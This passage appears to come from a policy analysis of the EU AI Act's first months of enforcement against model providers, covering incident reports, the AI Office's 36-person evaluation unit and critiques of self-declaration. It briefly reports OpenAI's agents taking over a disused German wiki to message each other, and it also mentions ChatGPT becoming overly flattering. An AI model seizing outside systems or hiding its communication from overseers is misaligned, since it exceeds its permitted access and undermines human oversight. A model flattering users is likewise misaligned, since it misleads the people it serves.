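The Commission therefore has a reasonable case about Sol and a weaker one about the prototype. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the intrusion under the Act, which suggests that the company thought it had some obligation. But a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law requires it.

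In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the company later filed an incident report with the Commission. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, but stressed that such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

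### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

Just before the powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100. Fortune reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office, and Mätzler writes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

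By a rough calculation, the unit's 36 people could examine about 20 models a year if they did nothing else. This assumes that examining one model takes five people 20 working days for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, or 400 person-days in all, and that each person works 220 days a year, which gives the unit 7,920 person-days. The unit could then check the main claims about the leading models, perhaps with outside experts, but could not also test how the models perform in hiring in 24 languages. If a serious evaluation takes several times as long, the unit would have to choose a handful of models.

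Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk lists the researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament among their supporters. The organisations want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims, such as those about training compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

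The criticism of self-declaration is largely right. Under the Code, providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and normally choose their own outside evaluators. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed how much readers of the public version can miss. Digital SME Alliance makes a similar point about the July intrusion. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from OpenAI, although Hugging Face detected it independently.

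Virkkunen has replied that the Commission stands ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. OpenAI has tightened controls on its research systems, which has slowed its work somewhat, and said that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. These measures are useful, but OpenAI arranged the review itself, whereas an evaluation under Article 92 would let the Commission decide what to test.

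Access to models was already an issue before August. IAPP reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once it had the power to do so.

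### What the first four months can show

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By 6 December there was no public record of a fine, a formal finding that a model provider had broken the Act, or a complaint from a downstream provider.

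The Commission issued no fines in the first four months of enforcement, but this is not evidence that providers comply or that the AI Office is weak. Before it can fine a company, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and hear the company's response, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Downstream providers may have complained in confidence, or they may not know that they can complain.

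The incidents that became public were easy to notice. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT in the week it became too flattering, Belo's staff could not log in, and Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. But a job applicant who is rejected five times sees each rejection separately and cannot tell that the same model produced them all. The lack of known cases of shared hiring bias is therefore weak evidence that such bias is rare.

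So far, enforcement has focused far more on hacking, security and copyright than on the information that model providers give their customers. This reflects the summer's events as well as the AI Office's priorities, and it may change. The AI Office could help by publishing how many complaints it receives from downstream providers, what they concern and how long it takes to answer them, without naming anyone. A decision on what a "good understanding" of a model requires would help the maker of the CV tool more than a large fine over a hacking incident.
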